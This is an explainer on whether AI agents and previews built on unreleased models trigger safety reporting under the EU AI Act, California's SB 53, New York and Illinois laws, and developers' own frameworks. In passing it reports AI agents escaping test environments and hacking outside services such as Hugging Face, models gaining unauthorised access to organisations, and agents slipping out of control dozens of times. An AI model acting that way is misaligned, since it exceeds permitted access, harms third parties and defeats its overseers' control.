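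The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. This goes further than Apollo, which thinks that pre-training alone does not trigger the Act. The Commission's position is easier to defend for a model that later goes on sale than for one that never does, because a company that sells a model must account for risks that arose during its development. Whether the duties cover a version such as Anthropic's Model 2 could depend on whether it came from the same pre-training run as a model already on the market.

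California's SB 53 avoids much of this argument by naming internal use expressly.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year companies had duties but faced no penalties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It can also demand access to a model, and can restrict the model on the Union market or withdraw it. Companies whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

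The first major cases are about accidents in testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission was investigating. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

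Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

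Whether the Act covers such tests is disputed. Bloomberg's sources, identified only as people familiar with the matter, thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers them. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing. The Commission already seems to apply one duty, incident reporting, to such models. It has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a code-sharing service. The Code requires a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

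These cases will not directly settle whether a product built on an unreleased model counts as a release. If the Commission can enforce duties on a model in testing, it can surely enforce them on one that people are paying to use. If the Commission loses because the research exemption applies, the product is still covered, since that exemption ends when the model reaches the market. A defeat would mainly weaken Apollo's argument about internal use.

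The Commission may find it harder to use its powers than to establish that it has them. Days before the powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the law is strong enough but the AI Office needs more money, expertise and political support. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that restricting a model has limits as a remedy, because the provider can reply that it has shut that model down and is now using a different one.

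## The view that American state laws already reach the product

Unlike the European rules, California law requires a public report by the day a new model reaches its first customer. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed laws with much the same wording. People who hold this view argue that a company selling an agent has made the model inside it available to others, so it must publish the report even if it has not released the model by name.

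This view is probably right about an agent that is sold openly. The argument is weaker for products that return only finished results. A company can also meet the duty with a very short report.

### Which models and companies the law covers

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The developer of a model between the two thresholds could have to send a full report to the AI Office but have no obligations in California.

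The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) or other material changes the developer later makes. If a company spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training and another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model. A browsing variant of a frontier model is also over the threshold, however little extra training it took.

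Outsiders may not be able to tell which products this covers, because developers don't have to publish the number of operations. By 1 January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. The definition of "deploy" is not on its list for review.

A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same definition of a frontier developer, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the term excludes companies that only build on other developers' models. If Microsoft launched its Bing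 chatbot today on an unreleased OpenAI model, OpenAI would therefore be responsible for the report on that model.

### What a developer must publish

A developer deploys a model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". By the time it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report on its website. Every frontier developer must include:

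- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and kinds of output the model supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow its own safety framework. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without real human supervision, or escaping control. A system card that contains all the required information counts as a transparency report.

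If the invented company from earlier is a large developer, it would have to publish its report on version A by 10 February, when the agent goes on sale. It could remove trade secrets and details that might endanger security, but it would have to explain what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 sets no minimum length or level of detail for the report it requires. If it had applied in February 2025, the paragraph that OpenAI added to its deep research announcement would have been a day late and would have lacked several required items, such as the role of outside evaluators. With a few more lines, though, its content might have been enough to comply. SB 53 would have guaranteed subscribers a report at launch, but OpenAI could still have withheld its biology findings, the information subscribers most needed, until the system card.

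### Whether an agent's users have the model

The case for covering agents starts with the word "use". The definition of "deploy" lists use, modification, copying and combination as alternatives, so use alone is enough. Someone who types a request into an agent and reads the model's answer is using the model in the ordinary sense. If that didn't count, a company could offer its best model to millions of people through a chat app without deploying it under the law.

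Two other passages in SB 53 support this reading. One defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which makes it harder to argue that customers receive a system rather than a model. The other directs courts to interpret the law "liberally" in line with its purposes, and the Legislature's stated aims include giving the public timely information.

A company could reply that modifying, copying and combining all involve direct access to a model, and that "use" should be read the same way. The transparency report must give the model's release date, which seems to imply that the model has been released. California's law also has no equivalent of the EU's recital 97.

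The reply is not very convincing for an agent that accepts open-ended requests. The company could give the agent's launch date as the release date. If "use" covered only people who can also modify, copy or combine the model, the word would add nothing to the list.

A code scanner is a harder case. Its customers submit code and get patches back, but they never instruct the model. The developer could argue that it alone uses the model and that customers use only the results, much as an accountant's clients don't use the accountant's software. The European Commission's guidelines cover a model that a company runs internally to provide a service, but SB 53 has no such provision. If a court accepted the developer's argument, the scanner would probably count as internal use, and the developer would report the risks to the state in confidence. The question doesn't arise for Claude Security, because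 its model is already on general sale.

### Previews and the exception for evaluation

A developer does not deploy a model by giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This exception clearly covers an outside laboratory that tests a model for dangerous abilities before launch. A company might also claim it for a preview, arguing that the preview collects users' ratings and complaints to improve the model.

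The word "primary" is a serious obstacle to the argument that collecting feedback keeps a launch from being a deployment. Companies learn from nearly everything they sell, so by that argument almost no launch would count as a deployment. Subscribers who pay $200 a month for an agent want their own work done, and the company wants their money as well as their feedback.

A free trial by a bank is as hard to classify under SB 53 as it is in Europe, because the bank and the developer may have different purposes and the law doesn't specify whose counts. A court would probably look at what the bank did, such as whether it had to report its findings and whether it used the repaired software.

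The exception depends on why each third party has access. A developer can give a model to twenty evaluators without deploying it, but selling it to one ordinary customer deploys it.

OpenAI's recent practice fits a broad reading of the duty. It published a system card for the GPT-5.6 preview during the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and another for the full release in July. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) discusses both cards. OpenAI may have published the first one voluntarily, so publishing it doesn't show that the company thought the law required it.

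Illinois has a slightly wider exception that also covers "researching" the frontier model. That may help academics who study a model's behaviour. It shouldn't help a company selling a research agent, because a subscriber who uses the agent to compare car insurance is not researching the model.

### New, substantially modified or neither

Under SB 53, a variant needs a report only if it is a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law defines neither phrase. Each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", and must follow its own test. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so they may have no written test.

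When a company trains a browsing variant of a model it has never let outsiders use, as OpenAI did with o3 for deep research, launching the variant looks like deploying a new frontier model, because customers have had no earlier version. The company might argue that the variant is only a minor modification of a model it already had in-house, but that argument would let any company avoid the report by making a small change to a secret model before selling it.

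It is less clear whether a variant needs its own report when it comes from a model already on sale, as Operator's model came from GPT-4o. The earlier training counts towards the threshold, so every fine-tuned variant of a frontier model is also a frontier model. But if every variant also counted as "new", the separate phrase about substantially modified versions would be redundant. The better reading is that such a variant needs its own report only if the change is substantial.

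Whether a change to a model is substantial may depend on what the developer chooses to measure. Training a model to operate a computer could greatly change what it can do while adding less than 1% to the computing power used. The developer would probably have to report that change if its framework measured abilities, but might not if it measured computing power.

Adding a tool such as a web browser or a code terminal raises a similar problem, because it may leave the model's weights unchanged. Europe's Code of Practice addresses such changes, but in California their treatment depends largely on the developer's framework.

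The same goes for version B, which the invented company releases in April. If the company's framework treats two more months of training as a substantial modification, the company must publish a second report. Otherwise the public may have only the February report on version A.

### Whether the report must name the model

The required items do not include the model's name, version or relationship to other models, so a developer could publish a report under the agent's name and describe "the model that powers this product". OpenAI did something close to this with ChatGPT agent, whose model it did not offer separately.

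SB 53 lists in detail what the company must publish, and the most natural reading is that the company doesn't have to publish anything else. A reasonable counterargument is that a report about a frontier model should let readers identify the model, and that risk results mean little if readers can't tell which version the company tested. A court might accept this argument because courts are instructed to interpret SB 53 liberally.

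A name alone wouldn't help much, since an unreleased model may have only an internal code name. It would be more useful to know in April whether version B came from the model inside the February agent, but the company doesn't have to reveal this.

SB 53 also bans misleading statements, but only those about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it and, for large developers, compliance with their frameworks. Microsoft's denial that it had used GPT-4 in India was about which model people were using, so a similar denial today would not obviously break this rule.

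### Use inside the company

SB 53 addresses internal use directly, so it avoids the European dispute on that point. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

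A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the Office. This provision doesn't itself require an assessment of every model. If the company's framework required an assessment only when staff used a model extensively, a version that a few engineers were trying out might never appear in a summary. Even if the company fully assessed version A, the summary could reach the Office in April, two months after the agent went on sale.

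Few people will read the summaries, because the Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know and they are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office will publish an annual report on safety incidents, with names removed, but the report doesn't have to include anything from the summaries. SB 53 expressly allows state officials to pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature and the federal government, but it doesn't mention sharing the summaries.

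### Where New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines "deploy" exactly as California does and has the same exception for development and evaluation.

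Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 7 July. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though its duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later. Apart from the dates, the table's Illinois entries follow the bill's engrossed Senate text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

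| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Access that is not deployment | Mainly to develop or evaluate the model | Same as California | Mainly to research, develop or evaluate the model |
| Filing needed to develop a frontier model | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
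| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

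The disclosure statements have the earliest trigger of any requirement in the three laws. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York or Illinois without one. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and it need not describe any model or its risks, so it would identify the developer of version A without revealing that version A existed.

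New York could do more through rulemaking. The office in charge, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, may consider further reporting and publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. For example, it could require developers to name the model inside a product. It may also share the internal-use summaries with other parts of government.

New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, but the definition of "deploy" in California's SB 53 mentions no place. A San Francisco company that first offered an agent only to customers in India would still be making its model available to third parties, although a court might decide that SB 53 doesn't extend to sales abroad. A foreign preview could therefore be less useful for delaying the report than it is under European law.

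The Illinois audits may matter most for products built on unreleased models. An independent auditor must check whether a large developer has complied with its duties, including publishing transparency reports, and may see unredacted documents. A good auditor would ask why the company treated a preview as an evaluation, or a new version as only slightly modified. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Morrison Foerster describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits.

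The penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of it, while the EU's AI Act allows up to 3%. New York originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the 2026 amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. In all three states, the penalties for missing reports apply only to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them.

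### The first year in California

Most public accusations under SB 53 so far concern what OpenAI published and whether it followed its own framework, rather than products launched without a report.

The first claim of a violation came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI had given its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a High rating for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at this rating against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had launched the model without them.

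OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

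The dispute shows a risk in the "substantially modified" test, which developers also write themselves. If OpenAI can explain after a launch what its framework meant, another company could do the same when asked why a new version had no report. Developers have to follow their own rules, but they have a strong incentive to write them loosely.

The Midas Project made further accusations in September. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied.

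*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face hack in July fell outside the law's disclosure rules. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

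California did act against OpenAI, but under older laws. The state opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued in November, and the title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own policies and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Since the attack came from experimental models in a test, the case is unlikely to settle whether selling an agent counts as deploying its model.

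*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others (2026), describes California's SB 53 as a critical first step but treats much of the law's practical effect as still undecided, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned before the law took effect that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That is less of a problem when a company launches an agent without publishing a report, because anyone can see that the report is missing. It is much harder to catch a company that wrongly decides a new version is not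 substantially modified, because outsiders can't compare the two versions' weights or see all the company's tests.

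## The view that developers' own promises leave a gap

California lets each large developer decide which changes to a model are big enough to need a new report. Developers' voluntary promises leave even more to their judgment. A company may promise to publish safety results for every "major deployment" or "frontier model release", then decide for itself whether a launch was major or the model was at the frontier. Critics think this leaves a gap, because a company can keep to the wording of its promises while people use a new model for weeks without any published information about its dangers.

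These promises still matter under the new laws. A Californian transparency report can be very short, and the full European report goes to a regulator. Outsiders still learn about a model's test results mostly from system cards, and companies largely decide what goes into them.

### What triggers each promise

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other leading AI companies pledged at the White House to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the current state of the art, as Nolan and Kahn recounted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). Each report was to cover the company's safety tests, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

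This wording fits products badly, because a company could argue that a research agent for $200 subscribers is not a public release of a model. The comparison with the state of the art also exempts a model that trails a rival's, even if that model is far more dangerous than anything the company has released before.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI and others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier "models or systems" before deploying them, to report publicly on capabilities and risks, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in the assessment. An agent is a system, so launching one looks like a deployment under these commitments. But the signatories set a deadline only for the assessment, not for the public report, and they may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial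 secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.

OpenAI's own policy is also stricter about testing than about publishing. The 15 April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. Examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, and any agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. On almost any reading, an agent like deep research would need testing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

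OpenAI promises to publish its findings only for "major deployments", a term it does not define. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, welcomes the wide scope for testing but doubts that the framework commits OpenAI to much. One reason is that outside evaluation happens only if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it.

OpenAI came closer to a definition when it announced the new text. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had done for six earlier launches. Those launches include Operator and deep research, both agents built on models that customers could not get by name. OpenAI therefore counts such an agent as a frontier model release, and could hardly argue later that the next one falls outside the promise. But the list also weakens the word "with", because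 it includes the deep research card, which was published late.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European laws. It covers models OpenAI has deployed externally. It also covers some internal use, where the danger is that a model will get around human oversight. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards or other reporting "when a model launches", but does not define "launches".

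This policy changes the meaning of "frontier" more than it changes the timing. Its scope follows the laws, whose definitions depend largely on the computing power used in training, so OpenAI can't exclude a model just because a better one exists. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

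OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting that older framework. By then, its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and early tests had suggested that its upcoming Astra model might reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the revision will bring safeguards together "across training and deployment".

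On 28 September OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would move one trigger earlier, into training, well before any product exists. The documentation would do little for an agent's first customers unless OpenAI also published it.

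The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety review before the external launch of a model that has reached one of several critical capability levels, and before some large-scale internal uses. Google has timed its public reports according to a separate practice, which it explained to reporters during the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Promise or practice | What triggers publication | What the company decides for itself |
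|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | A major public release of a model stronger than the state of the art | Whether the launch is major, and whether it is a public release of a model |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No date given | When to publish |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A "major deployment" | Which deployments are major |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | The moment "when a model launches" | What counts as a launch |
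| Google's practice, as explained in April 2025 | The production launch, with a full report once per model family | When a model stops being experimental |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, "experimental" but open to everyone

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled it experimental and published no safety report with it. Unlike the model inside deep research, it was released under its own name, so this dispute was only about the "experimental" label. Within days Google extended the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, because it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap", TIME reported.

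On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published the report because the release was experimental. She said Google used these limited releases to collect feedback and improve the model, and that at the production launch it would publish a model card describing tests it had already run. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, noted that, unlike its rivals, Google reported only on models it considered past the experimental stage.

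Doshi's argument is reasonable for a model that is still changing, because a report on it may soon be out of date. But this model seems to have changed very little, and a release to hundreds of millions of people isn't limited. On 16 April, 22 days after the first release, Google offered the model as a "preview" and published the model card. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, describes the preview as essentially the same model, which would mean that the main change was the label.

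The card was six pages long according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, or eight according to TIME, and had only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document reporting "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. People who defend computer networks would have wanted to know about these improvements when the model was released in March.

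Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its tests. He also thought it possible that Google had finished them but now withheld results until a model reached all its users. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". The newsletter Transformer pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to helping people build biological weapons. Google's model was supposedly better than theirs, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it posed the same risk.

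On 29 August 2025, PauseAI published an open letter from British parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 signatories, and the letter's web page later listed 63. The signatories argued in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (PauseAI UK, 2025) that calling a publicly accessible model experimental did not release Google from its obligations. They asked for a definition of deployment that included any publicly accessible model, a timeline for future safety reports, and the names of each model's outside testers and the dates of their work.

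In response, Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. It named the UK AI Security Institute, which is the British government's testing body, along with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the institute received the model only after its release on 25 March, so its findings could not have influenced Google's decision to launch.

Neither the White House nor the Seoul wording sets a deadline, which weakens the charge that Google published too late. The institute's late access is not a clear breach either, because the companies at Seoul promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The strongest charge concerns the promise to explain how governments take part in testing. Journalists asked Google about this directly in April, and it did not answer until August. Google therefore provided some of the names requested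 in the letter, but its statement to TIME did not address the definition of deployment.

### GPT-4.1, "not a frontier model"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, initially only through its API. It published no system card and did not plan one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI reasoned that its o3 and o4-mini models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But on launch day, customers could use o3 only inside deep research.

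OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o, the older model that did have a system card. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 percentage points higher on a benchmark of software tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. If "frontier" means a company's best model, the company never needs to report on its second-best, even if that model is far more capable than any it has reported on.

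Still, OpenAI had a decent argument that GPT-4.1 was unlikely to pose the gravest dangers. The company's thresholds are absolute, and it had found that o3 did not reach the High level in any tracked category, so a generally weaker model probably wouldn't either. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users on 14 May, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wrote that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence", as Windows Central reported. He added that it built on the safety work for GPT-4o, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*.

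That argument does not cover more ordinary failures, which can differ between closely related models. Researchers at the security company SplxAI tested GPT-4.1 with standing instructions written for GPT-4o, and then with new ones that followed OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1. The new instructions gave better results, but took four to five hours to get right. One of the researchers, Jurinčić, told CyberScoop that less specialised customers were far more likely to reuse their old instructions and take on the new weaknesses. He saw less difference than OpenAI did between testing a frontier model and testing a fine-tuned one.

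OpenAI did not write a card afterwards, but in May it published GPT-4.1's scores on a new web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub. The scores covered areas such as refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to bypass the safeguards. This answered part of the complaint a month late, but the hub left out the biological and cybersecurity tests that a full card would normally include.

### Publishing at first public use

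The parliamentarians' definition of deployment suggests a simple rule. A company would publish its safety results on the day the public can first use a model, in any product and under any label. Google would have had to publish a report on 25 March 2025 and OpenAI on 14 April. OpenAI would also have had to publish one for deep research on the day it launched.

Someone would have to define "the public". The letter describes a model that anyone on the internet can use, but companies open many previews only to subscribers or a limited group. A sensible test would treat a product as public, and so covered by the rule, unless the company vets each customer. A product that anyone can get by paying or joining a waiting list would therefore be public.

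One reply is that companies update their models constantly. OpenAI noted in the 2025 framework that it could deploy better models more often than ever. In the first nine months of 2026 it launched at least GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's 5 March release notes describe GPT-5.4 as having taken over the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. A full card for every adjustment would delay useful fixes, and few people would read it.

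The rule can allow for this by requiring less for smaller changes. A correction to the model's tone might need one dated line stating which tests the company repeated and whether the scores changed. For larger changes, OpenAI would only have to edit and publish a summary, because under its framework it already runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment and compiles the results in an internal Capabilities Report. The objection also hardly applies to a product built on an unreleased model, since a company's first public use of a new model is not a small update.

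A more serious worry is that a fixed launch date could rush safety work. If a report is due that day, safety staff may spend the last week writing when they should be testing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* alleges that OpenAI has previously rushed tests to avoid delaying a launch. It suggests that companies leave a safety margin by assuming a model is somewhat more capable than its tests show, so that they need not complete every test before launch.

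Extra time does not guarantee a good report. Google took 22 days to publish a model card that critics called meagre. A better arrangement would have two deadlines, much like those for the interim and full reports in Europe's Code of Practice. The company would publish a short statement on launch day and the full card within about a month. The statement would have to include more than the bare rating that OpenAI first gave for deep research. A few more lines could have covered which version was tested, the main scores, how far they were from the thresholds, and any tests still unfinished.

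Companies also reply that a closely related model already has a card. Under OpenAI's framework, a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. Google said in April 2025 that it would publish its fuller report "once per model family". Bankston objected that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the model they came from.

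This reply justifies publishing a shorter report, but not skipping the report altogether. A company that relies on an older card could name it, list what has changed and explain in a page why the old results still apply. Outsiders could then dispute the comparison, as SplxAI in effect did with GPT-4.1. If an agent runs on an unreleased model, the company may have no suitable card to cite. When OpenAI launched deep research, for example, its newest card was for o3-mini, a smaller and weaker model.

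### What companies publish now

Since spring 2025, the largest developers have moved much closer to publishing a card when a model is first used. OpenAI published an addendum to its o3 card in May 2025 for Codex, a coding agent built on a fine-tuned version of o3, and another to its GPT-5 card in September for GPT-5-Codex. An addendum is short and covers what is new, so it answers most of the objection about small updates. Google called Gemini 3 Pro a preview when it launched the model in November 2025, but still published a model card the same day. Eight months earlier, it had treated a similar label as a reason to wait.

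OpenAI went further in June 2026 with its card for the restricted preview of GPT-5.6, and in August it disclosed a danger before any launch. It reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased Astra. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Companies often have commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model secret, but OpenAI evidently decided it could name this one and describe its most dangerous ability.

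These examples address much of the complaint about timing, but less of the complaint that companies choose what to report. The Midas Project's objection to the missing risk tiers is an example of the second complaint. A company that usually publishes on time can still make an exception, as OpenAI did with deep research.

OpenAI's governance framework may be harder to disregard, because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If OpenAI again sold an agent built on a new frontier model before publishing the model's card, the state could argue that the model had launched. OpenAI could answer that it had launched only a product, and a court would have to decide what the company meant by "launches".

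## The view that restricted access is itself a safeguard

Developers answer this criticism by saying that limited access is one of their safety measures. They first let a few vetted people use a model, or offer it only inside a product that does one job, so that they can find its faults while any harm is still easy to contain. On this view, a rule that treats limited access as a full release would punish companies for being careful.

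Supporters of this view argue that testing misses some problems because testers only try the uses they think of, and customers soon find others. If the first customers are two hundred people the developer has vetted, it can log what they do, phone them when something goes wrong and cut off their access within minutes. It can then fix the problems before millions of people run into them.

Who gets a model first also matters in cybersecurity, because a model that finds software weaknesses helps both attackers and defenders. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the page for Google's restricted-access scheme, describes early access as a "critical head start" for bodies such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. They can repair their systems before attackers have an equally good tool.

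If a company must publish the same long report for two hundred users as for two hundred million, it has less reason to start with two hundred. It might instead release the model to everyone at once, or keep it for its own staff.

A small pilot contains harm well but finds rare faults slowly, which weakens this argument. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, and 200 vetted users each hold ten conversations a day. They will encounter it about once every 50 days, so a two-week pilot will probably miss it. A million users at the same rate would encounter it about 100 times a day. Vetted users are also poor judges of how well the safeguards resist attack, since few of them attempt one. They are better at noticing where the safeguards interfere with legitimate work.

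### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and decided not to put it on general sale. The main reason was that the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic instead gave it to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme's terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

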